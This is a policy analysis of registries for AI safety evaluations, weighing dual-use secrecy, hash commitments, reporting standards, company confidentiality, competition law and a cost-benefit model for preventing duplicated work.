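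*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that people who defied the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. A vote on registry entries wouldn't silence someone like Ellsberg, who could still go to a newspaper, but for the same reason it gives only limited protection against a researcher determined to publish.

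A registry could also make researchers think about misuse earlier. Smith and Sandbrink suggest using registries to ask researchers about it before the work begins, when a team can still change its plan. They acknowledge that much of the riskiest biological research is exploratory, so there may be no research plan to assess.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding information can also increase risk. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. A journal let them publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

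Outside checks have corrected misleading results in AI too. OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, later ran its recommended version, which requires finding all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The newer model was probably better at virology, and outsiders could show this only because they had the test.

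Many registry entries would reveal very little, because the question, the model, the date and a contact are enough for another team to notice an overlap and ask for details. The Frontier Model Forum puts the research question, the scientific field and the general method in its public tier, except where the question itself would reveal a dangerous scenario.

### Short entries and embargoes

A short entry keeps methods and prompts private while still letting another team find the study before starting its own, but it may be too vague to show whether two studies are the same. "Virology, Model X" could describe a set of exam questions or a trial with novices in a laboratory. A team might drop a planned study that differed from the registered one, or continue with one that was nearly identical. A few more fields would help, such as the type of test and the participants' level of expertise, both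 of which are in the Frontier Model Forum's public tier.

An embargo hides an entry for a fixed period. Animal researchers can already embargo their preregistrations, according to *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments*. Embargoes are most useful when someone can fix the problem in the meantime. For a weakness in a particular model, the Frontier Model Forum suggests waiting until the developer has fixed it or a set time has passed, such as 12 months.

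An embargo hides the entry just when other teams could use it to choose a different project. The entry can prevent duplication only by teams that start after the embargo ends, and by then the model may be out of date. It would be better to publish a short entry immediately and embargo only the details.

### Restricted access

The closest working arrangement in biosecurity comes from Microsoft, where researchers found that AI tools could defeat the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They worked confidentially on a fix with suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers, and published their findings in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the fix.

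The journal *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, in which a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the data and code, sorted into tiers by risk. Researchers who want access state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

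The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the risk falls and for moving it to another organization if the non-profit closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the arrangement running. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes no leading journal had done so before.

This protects the materials from one study, but a registry also has to help people find studies. Smith and Sandbrink recommend repositories that restrict access to files but let anyone search their descriptions, and cite Harvard Dataverse as an example. An AI registry built this way would let anyone find an evaluation and let approved teams reuse it. If the registry restricted the descriptions too, it could prevent duplication only among approved teams.

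Approval can also exclude people with good reasons for access. Smith and Sandbrink mention complaints that one genetic database is needlessly hard to access, and warn that judging applicants by their institution's record may be unfair to researchers elsewhere. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* tries to balance security with fair access by matching restrictions to how dangerous a tool is. Even strict approval can't stop an approved user from leaking a file. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends keeping a record of who has used sensitive data, which could help investigators trace a leak and might deter one.

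### A trusted intermediary

Teams that don't want to show each other their plans could send them to a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute. Its staff would look for overlaps and offer to introduce the teams, as a funder could for its applicants. Because the staff could read the full methods, they could recognise duplicates that short public entries wouldn't reveal. But they could help only the teams that sent them plans.

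The Frontier Model Forum includes "third-party facilitators" among those who may receive sensitive details, but no organization seems to offer this matching service for AI evaluations.

Even revealing that two plans overlap could be dangerous. Someone could submit a fake plan about a particular threat to find out whether anyone was studying it. The institute could make this harder by accepting plans only from organizations it had identified, and by asking the first team before telling the second about the match. Holding many of the field's most dangerous plans in one place would also make the institute an attractive target for hackers. Companies would also have commercial secrets to protect.

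### Hash commitments

A team that keeps its plan secret can still prove later that it had one. It runs the file containing the plan through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code with a date. The same file always produces the same code, and with a good hash function it is practically impossible to find a different file that produces that code. When the team releases the plan, anyone can run the procedure again and check that the codes match.

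falsify, a program for registering claims about AI models, comes with an example. The user records a claim that a model will reach an accuracy of at least 0.90, and the program returns a code that begins with "a3f9" and ends with "c821". The model then scores 0.934, and the program confirms that the claim is unchanged and the model met the target. If the user had changed the target after seeing the score, the codes would no longer match and the program would report tampering.

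Another team searching the registry would see only the date and the code, not the model or the subject. It couldn't find an overlap by hashing its own plan either, because two teams that described the same idea in even slightly different words would get codes that looked unrelated. With the widely used function SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

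A standard form could give identical plans identical codes, but then outsiders could uncover a plan by guessing. If the form allowed 50 models, 40 harms and 20 pass marks, there would be only 40,000 possible plans. A computer could hash all of them in about a second and see which one matched a registered code.

Teams can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the plan before hashing it, as in the commitment schemes that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes. Identical plans then produce different codes, which hides the plan from honest teams as well as attackers. The commitment therefore can't prevent duplication until its author reveals the plan.

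According to falsify's documentation, a timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not that the team ran the test afterwards. A team could also commit to ten plans with ten different pass marks and reveal only the one that suited its result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes more generally that checking committed items can't show that nothing is missing. A registry could help by listing every commitment under its team's name, so that readers would notice the nine unrevealed plans.

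### How STREAM handles omissions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria for a good report, such as explaining which threat the test concerns, how testers brought out the model's best performance, and how human experts scored. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

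A developer can leave out a dangerous detail without losing the point if it confirms in the report that it gave that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. This requirement also makes it harder for researchers to invent security concerns to excuse poor records, a risk that Smith and Sandbrink raise.

STREAM also asks for one example question and answer from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. McCaslin and colleagues' sample hides the organism and the laboratory steps, but it still shows what kind of answer the question requires, roughly how much text they removed, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

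Reed and colleagues argue that a private test keeps many of its benefits if a single question is published. They applied the STREAM standard to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the standard did, and found no example questions. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in so little detail that readers couldn't tell whether it tested factual recall or planning.

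Under the standard, developers should also say which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one sample text, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems.

A registry could apply the same rule to each field of an entry. If a team withheld something, the field would show that and name whoever had checked it. The checker's statement would help readers trust the result, but it wouldn't let another team reuse the test. That team could ask the checker whether the hidden test resembled the one it was planning.

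## Company secrecy, competition law and confidential registries

A company that publicly registers an evaluation reveals more to its competitors than the subject of the test. If a developer enters "hacking skills, Model X, starting March 3", rivals learn that Model X exists, and they can guess when it may ship, because developers usually run such tests shortly before a release. If the company registers a second test of the model's safeguards in April, rivals may guess that the first went badly. An entry for an alignment project could show which research directions the company tried and gave up, knowledge that may have cost it millions of dollars.

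An unreleased model's name and release date are probably the most sensitive details, but a registry doesn't need them to prevent most duplication. Only organizations with access to the model can test it, and the developer knows who they are, so it can divide the work among them. Companies are more likely to duplicate each other when they build private tests for the same biological threat or spend months on the same alignment method. They could register that work without naming a model.

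Abandoned research directions are harder to share safely because they are what a later team needs to know about. The leading companies also have the least reason to share them. Wang found that drug companies benefited more from compulsory disclosure in medical areas where they had less expertise. The most advanced AI developer would therefore probably reveal more than it learned.

### How competition changes what drug companies report

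Drug companies withhold more trial results when competition increases. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that a company became 13% less likely to report a trial's results after the FDA approved a competitor's drug.

An earlier draft, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022), explains the method. Kao looked at approvals of drugs that the FDA had reviewed quickly because they seemed likely to be a significant improvement. These reviews took 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74 days, so competitors couldn't predict the exact date. Kao compared trials that began before and after an approval for the same disease. On average, companies reported 41% of trials within two years, and an approval lowered that by 5.3 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 13%.

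Companies withheld good results as well as bad ones. Reporting fell by similar amounts for drugs that went on to the next stage of development and drugs that didn't. Kao suggests that companies feared competitors would learn from their results, use them in comparisons between products, or cite them to challenge a later patent. An AI company might keep quiet about a safety method because it works, so a missing result in a registry wouldn't necessarily mean the project failed.

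This secrecy can lead competitors to waste effort. Merck had evidence that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but withheld it because it feared comparisons with Pfizer's Celebrex. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer stopped its Celebrex trials and turned to studying the drug's safety. Kao points out that Pfizer could have avoided some of this work or started it sooner if Merck had disclosed its evidence.

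Commercial motives don't explain all the pattern. When Kao compared diseases with more and less competition, the link between competition and missing results was about three quarters as strong in publicly funded trials as in private ones. Public funders have no market share to protect, so something else about diseases with more competition must also discourage reporting. The evidence from approval dates is more convincing, because reporting didn't start to fall before the approvals.

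Kao also found that companies registered their trials later in diseases with more competition. This is only a correlation, but late registration by competitors would be a serious problem for a registry meant to prevent duplication. Competing teams are the most likely to be working on the same question, and they would not learn of each other's work in time to avoid repeating it.

Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025), in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures*, found that companies disclosed their results faster under intense competition, which seems at first to contradict Kao. But the companies also changed their registered aims more extensively and were more likely to link their results to positively worded journal articles. According to Informa Connect, an events and news company, the changes included new primary outcomes and different timings or methods for measuring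 an outcome. The University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* explains that companies made some of these changes after the trial had ended, though some such changes are justified.

The two results may be compatible. Rathee and her colleagues studied companies that the law required to report. Kao's sample includes many trials whose sponsors had more choice about reporting, and the FDA didn't issue its first notice for missing results until April 2021. Perhaps companies that can stay silent do so, while those that must report try to control how the results look. If so, a deadline alone would improve an AI registry's coverage without making companies report more honestly. The registry would also have to keep every old version of an entry visible to readers.

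### Delayed publication in medicine

US law ordinarily keeps the registry entry for a new medical device private until the FDA clears the device. Under federal regulations, the government then has 30 days to publish the entry. A company can ask for earlier publication.

Drug companies don't get this protection. The government publishes their entries within 30 days of receiving them, so competitors can see most trials while they are still running. The industry has worked under this rule for years, which suggests that companies can survive rivals knowing their plans. But Kao notes that drug companies have strong reasons to patent a product before its first trial. AI developers rely more on secrecy, and a patent would do little to protect a training method that a competitor could use in secret.

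The option to delay results by up to two years has a safeguard that an AI registry could copy. If a company delays a trial's results while seeking approval for a new use of an existing product, it must request the same delay for every trial of the product for that use that its application must include. Otherwise it could publish its good results immediately and hold back the bad ones.

The European Union tried a more flexible system, in which sponsors of clinical trials could ask to defer publishing some documents for up to seven years after a trial ended, mainly to protect commercial secrets. The European Medicines Agency's *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* announced the end of this option. According to ACT EU, an EU programme on clinical trials, the new publication schedule applies to applications submitted on or after June 18, 2024.

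The law firm Cooley reports in *EMA Adopts Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) that a public consultation found the old system complex in practice. For each trial, a sponsor had to decide what to redact and what to publish later. The new rules require fewer documents to be published and set in advance when each will be published.

An AI registry would do better to start with a fixed schedule for disclosure. If companies could request their own delays, staff would have to judge whether each secret was genuine, with far less information than the companies had. The delay would also have to be much shorter than seven years, because by then nobody would be using a test of a 2026 model to choose between projects.

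### What AI developers tell the EU

The EU already has a confidential channel for evaluation results. Developers can choose to use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs say they wrote it assuming that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

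A developer that signs the Code agrees to send a report on each such model to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must include all evaluation results that help explain the model's most serious risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring and how testers brought out the model's best performance. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which make it harder to show only the model's most reassuring answers.

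The developer can't black out commercial secrets in the copy it sends to the AI Office, because only national security law justifies a redaction. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it immediately provides an interim report that includes its reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable.

The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. Few companies would put that in a public registry, so confidentiality lets the AI Office obtain information that the public can't. But the outline covers training techniques, expected capabilities and safeguards, and doesn't have to list the evaluations the company is planning.

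The reports are much better for storing results than for preventing duplication, because they arrive after the tests are finished and other developers can't read them. The public may get a summary, but only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The reports also do not fully prevent selective reporting. The developer decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office has no earlier list of planned tests to check them against. The AI Office can ask for more detailed evaluation records, which developers must keep for at least 10 years after release, but it would still need some reason to suspect that a test was missing.

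### When a developer can rely on earlier tests

The Code tries to limit some repetition by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that still apply. They can also do less for a model they judge "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and they make that judgment separately for each type of risk.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. It must first look for new ways the smaller model could cause serious harm, then run quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability in question. The smaller model qualifies if it scores no higher than the large one, apart from trivial differences, and the company knows of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in these tests.

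A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. This could save considerable work, since the Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

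This rule will rarely let one company rely on another's tests. A developer must know enough about the reference model to compare its own model with it. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about models for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers set in training). Competitors seldom share that much. A confidential database of scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a score alone doesn't show how similar two models are.

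The exemption can also rest on weak evidence, and reusing an old conclusion saves effort only if it was reached carefully. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

### Government testing, model registries and audits

The US government has its own arrangement for testing models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of the framework. Outside evaluators therefore can't tell which tests the government runs, or whether their own would repeat them.

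In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. A warning from one member could save another the work of discovering the same weakness. University researchers and companies outside the association benefit only if someone passes the warning on.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a database of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register could face a fine based on their annual turnover, and businesses would have to verify that any such model they used was registered. The proposal doesn't require developers to hold a licence, and governments would keep the database "pragmatically confidential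 and secure".

Such a database would list models rather than studies, unlike a trial registry. An entry would include the results of the developer's evaluations, but not tests that were planned or under way. The database could still help a study registry by giving each model an official name. Evaluators could then avoid listing the same model under several spellings, as happened in Every Eval Ever.

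Auditors with access to a developer's private information could check whether it has registered every evaluation it ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts this kind of access, including records of the company's computing use and interviews with staff. The public would see a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full version.

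Auditors can promise more when the audit goes deeper. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of depth. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A company determined to hide a bad result could therefore probably still hide it.

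### Competition law

Competitors who share plans may break competition law. US and EU law prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing future prices or launch dates is generally riskier than sharing old results.

Suppose three AI developers can each see from a registry that the other two won't be ready to release a model before June. Each can then postpone its release without fear of losing customers. Customers wait longer for a better product, even though the companies never discussed a delay.

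Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders entered into an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegation could make company lawyers more nervous about any joint list of plans, even though it isn't about shared safety tests.

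Sharing a test is very different from agreeing to delay releases. If two companies use the same virology test, each can still release its model whenever it likes, and both save the cost of writing the test. The EU's Code explicitly recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. If the companies instead agree to postpone their releases, they limit what customers can buy, even if they have a good reason.

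Dividing up research falls somewhere between the two. A company that sees a competitor's registry entry and independently decides to study something else probably faces fairly low legal risk. The risk is greater if the two companies agree that one will study deception and the other sabotage, because they have stopped competing on both. The harm to customers would be small if the companies published everything they found, but it could be larger if the research also improved their products, as alignment research often does.

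Industry leaders disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

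Guidance on competition law would probably be enough for a registry of test methods and safety research, because the registry can leave out prices, launch dates and product plans. An exemption from the law matters more to companies that want to agree on a pause. Tying the registry to an exemption would be a mistake, because the registry would then have to wait until a much harder argument was settled.

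### What a confidential registry could prevent

The trusted intermediary from the previous section, such as a regulator or government institute, could protect commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones by running a registry that only its staff can read. When staff found an overlap, each company would decide separately whether to continue, change its plan or ask for an introduction. Staff would have to keep launch dates and other commercial details confidential, or the registry would become a channel for the exchanges that competition law is meant to prevent.

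The matching wouldn't be difficult, because there are so few companies at the frontier. Fifteen companies make 105 pairs, and a small team could get to know all of their research programmes. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly with auditors. A registry could use the same approach to compare plans without letting staff read them in full.

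Low participation would hurt a confidential registry more than a public one. Suppose 60% of teams register, and whether one team registers has no bearing on whether another does. In a public registry, a team that searches has a 60% chance of finding an earlier team with the same idea, even if it never registers anything itself. In a confidential registry, staff can spot the overlap only if both teams have submitted their plans, and the chance of that is:

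0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

Universities and non-profits would lose the most from a confidential registry. They could submit their own plans and hope to hear about a match, but they couldn't look through the entries to find a question that nobody was studying. They also couldn't find a failed project and ask the company what had gone wrong.

The staff could also compare each plan with the results and ask for any that were missing. The EU's system lacks this check, because the AI Office sees finished evaluations but no list of what the company intended to run. The comparison would take staff time, though, and in 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter described the AI Office's staff as exceptional but few, and busy with urgent deadlines. They recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

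Even a diligent regulator doesn't necessarily keep the public informed. The FDA had the results of the failed antidepressant trials, but doctors who relied on medical journals saw few of them. A confidential AI registry could likewise leave outside researchers unaware of most of the results it holds.

The rule for medical devices suggests a way to reduce this problem. A confidential entry could become public automatically on the day the company releases the model, since the model's existence and launch date are no longer secret by then. Some models are never released, so the registry would also need a final deadline, such as a year after registration. The same deadline could apply to work that isn't tied to a particular model, such as a new test or an alignment method. Once an entry was public, outsiders could see which evaluations the company had planned and ask about any without results.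 Until then, they would depend on the registry's staff to tell them if someone else was already doing the same work.

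## Would a registry pay for itself, and in which form

Every team that uses a registry spends time on it, but only a few will discover that they were about to repeat someone else's work. Whether the savings cover the cost depends on five numbers:

saving per entry = d × s × a × w × C

- d is the share of projects that overlap with an earlier one.
- s is the chance that a search finds the earlier project.
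- a is the chance that the team then drops the overlapping work.
- w is the share of that work that is waste, since some repetition is useful.
- C is the cost the team can still avoid when it searches.

A registry breaks even if this saving equals the cost of registering plus the expected harm from what the entry reveals.

### Two examples

Suppose d = 0.13, s = 0.8, a = 0.3 and w = 0.5. These values are illustrations, not measurements. For a project with $10,000 left to spend, the expected saving is:

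0.13 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $156

For a $200,000 evaluation, the average saving per entry is $3,120. Only about one entry in 32 (0.13 × 0.8 × 0.3) leads a team to drop anything, so these averages spread one team's saving over 32 entries.

The 13% is the share of COVID-19 reviews in PROSPERO that Beresford and colleagues counted as duplicates. They checked four of 17 COVID-19 topics, and they suspect that people who knowingly duplicate a review are less likely to register it. If 24% of would-be duplicators found an earlier entry and gave up (0.8 × 0.3, as in the example), the original overlap must have been about 16% to leave 13% in the register.

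For AI research, d could be much lower. At 2.5%, the middle of Clancy's range for simultaneous discoveries, the savings fall to $30 and $600, though that range probably understates duplicated effort.

The formula also assumes that the useful half of a repeated study is worth what it costs, which is $100,000 for a $200,000 study. If that half is worth twice as much, a team that drops the study gives up as much value as it saves, so the registry has saved nothing. This could easily happen with a second safety test before a release.

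### Which number matters most

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the saving, so the one that varies most matters most. The table changes one number at a time in the $200,000 example. The ranges are guesses, but the low value for s is close to the share of COVID-19 treatment reviews that teams registered in PROSPERO.

| Number | Low value | Saving | High value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
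| d, overlap | 0.02 | $480 | 0.20 | $4,800 |
| s, search succeeds | 0.25 | $975 | 0.95 | $3,705 |
| a, team changes course | 0.05 | $520 | 0.60 | $6,240 |
| w, share that is waste | 0.20 | $1,248 | 0.80 | $4,992 |
| C, avoidable cost | $10,000 | $156 | $1,000,000 | $15,600 |

*C* matters most and is also the easiest to find out, because teams have budgets. Of the other four quantities, *a* is the most uncertain, because the PROSPERO survey reached only people who had carried on with their reviews.

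The cost of a single AI evaluation varies even more than the table shows. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 per evaluation on their cheapest agent benchmark, and skipped one run that they expected to cost about $20,000. With the values from the first example, the expected saving from registering a run would be 20 cents at the lower cost and $312 at the higher one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* gives a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. The expected saving there is $2.54, less than the cost of three minutes of a researcher's time.

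An entry should therefore cover a whole study, not each run. Registering even a study with 50 runs at $163 would save only $127. Most studies worth registering need human experts, novices in a laboratory, months of engineering or very long training runs.

Cheaper computing won't necessarily change this. *The Price of Progress (2025)* found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even though the price of running a model was falling. It also notes that high costs affect small academic groups most. One long-context benchmark cost $5,000 to run on GPT-4, a minor expense for a company, but a university group might not be able to afford a second run.

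### What an entry costs

The US National Library of Medicine's *Supporting Statement A* (2020) estimates how many hours researchers spend on ClinicalTrials.gov under the reporting rule that took effect in 2017. It also gives pay rates, which are double average or median wages.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First registration | 8 | $558 |
| Eight updates | 16 | $1,116 |
| First results report | 40 | $4,441 |
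| Two updates to the results | 20 | $2,220 |

Registration and its updates cost $1,673 in total. With the values in the first example, a project would need about $107,000 of avoidable spending to justify this cost. If the team also had to file results, the total cost would be about $8,300 and the avoidable spending needed would be about $534,000. If preventing duplication were the only benefit, the $200,000 evaluation would therefore justify a trial-style registration but not a trial-style results report. Results reports also reduce publication bias, which the formula leaves out.

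These hours are officials' estimates. The Library's sources for results reports ranged from 6 to 60 hours, and it chose a figure towards the top. COGR, an association of US research universities, complained in *Key Concerns with the Proposed Rule for Clinical Trials Registration and Results* that the government's estimate had already risen from 25 hours to 40 and then 50. The National Institutes of Health's *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026) still uses 8 hours for registration and 40 for results, and puts the total for all studies at 1.41 million hours a year, roughly the working time of 700 people.

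Running ClinicalTrials.gov costs far less than the time researchers spend entering their studies. The National Library of Medicine put the government's annual cost at $10.9 million, or about $560 for each new study, and the value of researchers' time at $99.9 million. Most of the government's money went to contract staff, including 39 reviewers, analysts, administrators and project managers. Shortening the form would therefore save more than building a cheaper website.

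AI researchers would not need a form as long as the one for drug trials. *PROSPERO at one year* reported that most users completed that registry's form within an hour. At the Library's lower rate, an hour costs about $70, which would be worth spending on a project with at least $4,500 of avoidable spending. But if an AI researcher's time costs $200 an hour, an hour-long form alone would cost more than the $156 that registration would save on a $10,000 project.

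Registrants can avoid much of the typing if the registry reuses a description of the study that they have already submitted elsewhere. The UK's Health Research Authority sends details from a sponsor's trial application directly to ISRCTN, a trial registry, according to its page *Registering a clinical trial*. An AI funder could send details from grant applications to a registry in the same way, and the applicant would only have to check the entry.

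Even a small chance of serious harm can cancel the saving. Registering the $200,000 evaluation saves an expected $1,447 after $1,673 in registration costs. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the entry causes $14.5 million of damage would cancel that. For dangerous subjects, this is a strong reason to publish only a short entry. Any harm from teams waiting for each other's results would add to the expected damage.

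The costs and savings also go to different teams. A team saves money by searching the registry, but it gains little by registering its own work, which mainly helps later teams. If every team skips registration for this reason, there will be nothing to find, so someone usually has to make registration compulsory.

### A public registry of plans for all alignment projects

Nobody could enforce registration across the whole field, but funders could enforce it for their own grants. UKRI's *MRC policy for registration and publication of clinical trials* requires researchers with a grant from the UK's Medical Research Council to register their trials with ISRCTN. The council pays the fee if they included it in their application. They must report the registration number no later than 12 months after the study starts. Many AI projects would be over by then, so an AI funder would have to ask for the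 number before the first payment.

If most teams took part, they could avoid duplicating both finished and current projects, and readers could see which studies had never reported results. But participation would probably be low. If 30% of teams registered, s would fall from 0.8 to 0.24, and the saving on a $10,000 project would fall from $156 to $47, less than the cost of an hour spent on the form. Teams would then have less reason to search the registry and even less reason to register.

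Many entries for exploratory projects would also go out of date. A registry that covers every project makes sense only if registering takes a few minutes, for instance because the funder's software fills in the form. Otherwise it would be better to exempt small projects.

### A registry limited to costly evaluations

A limit of $50,000 would exempt most student projects and routine benchmark runs. For a project costing that much, the expected saving is $780. Three hours of a team's time to search, register and update the entry would cost about $210.

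The registry also needs staff. The contract reviewers and other non-programming staff at ClinicalTrials.gov cost about $161,000 each. If an AI registry employed one such person and every evaluation cost $200,000, it would need about 55 entries a year to break even. With 100 entries, it would have a net gain of about $130,000, but a second employee would turn that into a loss. An existing institute could run the registry more cheaply than a new organization because it already has computers, lawyers and managers.

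Government institutes could start by registering their own evaluations and requiring registration in the contracts they award. Developers could require it of outside evaluators who want early access to a model. Companies would probably register their internal tests only if the law required it. Public entries might have to omit the names of unreleased models.

This design could prevent two groups from building the same expensive test or recruiting novices for the same study. It could also reduce selective reporting if each entry fixed the number of attempts and the scoring method.

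The registry could fail if companies stayed out, since they run many of the most expensive tests. Teams could avoid the requirement by dividing a $90,000 evaluation into two $45,000 ones. To prevent this, staff could add up everything a team spends on the same question within a year.

A fee could make the registry less dependent on one funder. According to ISRCTN's *FAQs*, researchers or their institutions pay a fee for each study, which covers the editorial team's costs. If ISRCTN closed, its records would move to another registry in the World Health Organization's network. PROSPERO is free but relies on funding from one public body. Pieper and Rombey warn that this funding could end, as it did for two other databases run by the same centre. An AI registry would probably have to charge funders instead of researchers, because researchers would skip registration to avoid the fee if they could.

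### A results repository without advance registration

The calculation is different for a repository because several teams may use one result. Suppose software uploads the results of a $163 benchmark run and a researcher spends ten minutes checking them, which costs about $18.50 at the Library's higher rate. The savings cover the cost of checking if about one result in nine replaces a new run. If a stored $20,000 run spared one team from repeating it, the savings would cover the cost of checking more than 1,000 others.

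A registry would be worthwhile only if software did most of the reporting. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of medical research, cites a former registry manager who considered structured results reporting by far the hardest task for a registry. AI evaluators have an advantage because their programs already record the model, settings and answers. Studies with human participants would be harder to report this way.

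Journals, conferences and funders could require researchers to upload the results behind a published claim. If uploading were voluntary, researchers would probably upload far fewer results than plans. The National Institutes of Health expects studies not covered by the law or its own funding policy to produce about 23,000 new registrations a year, but only 2,100 first results reports. Some of the studies without results will still be running, but the gap is very large.

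A repository can't show teams which studies are still under way, and it does little to prevent selective reporting, since a team can upload its best result and leave out the rest. A large repository could make this problem worse, because readers may assume it contains everything.

### A confidential registry kept by funders or government institutes

Funders already have the project plans and can refuse to fund needless repetition, so they could start a registry without asking researchers for more work. If this raised s to 0.95 and a to 0.6, the expected saving on a $200,000 project would be $7,410.

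But a single funder sees only the applications it receives. If these cover 30% of the projects that a new project might repeat, the saving falls to about $2,220. Several funders could share summaries if applicants had agreed. To include company research, a government would probably have to require companies to register it with a regulator or an institute that they trusted with their secrets.

Staff could check for missing results, but the public would have to trust them to do it and to publish what they found. The registry could fail if information leaked, funding ended, or staff gave the work low priority. Researchers might also propose more conventional projects if they feared losing a grant because their project roughly resembled someone else's.

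A registry can list a project while keeping some of its details confidential. ISRCTN publishes a minimal record for trials whose sponsors have agreed a deferral with the regulator. An AI funder could likewise publish a project's subject and a contact address when it awards the grant, and release the details later.

This is probably the cheapest of the four designs to try, because a funder could run the comparison on applications it has already received. A registry of costly evaluations could follow, using the same form and staff.

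### A trial of similarity alerts

A funder could measure the effect of these warnings with a randomized trial. Its software would compare every application with a list of public projects, so no applicant would see another's confidential plan. Staff would check the matches and then show the warnings to a random half of the applicants whose projects overlap with a listed one.

One group would see the similar projects, with links and contact details. The other would receive only a general reminder to check for earlier work. Both groups would have two weeks to revise their applications. Assessors who didn't know which group an applicant was in would compare the two versions and record whether the team had:

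- withdrawn the project
- changed its question or method
- arranged to work with the earlier team
- explained why repetition was useful
- made no important change.

The assessors should judge the substance of the plan, because some applicants will only reword it to look more original. They should also decide, before seeing the revisions, whether the original overlap was wasteful. Otherwise the trial might count an alert as a success when it led a team to drop a useful check. The funder would also need to test whether assessors agree with each other. The developers of the planned tool for medical reviews intend to do this, according to AlphaGalileo's *A New Tool to Spot Duplicative Reviews* (2026).

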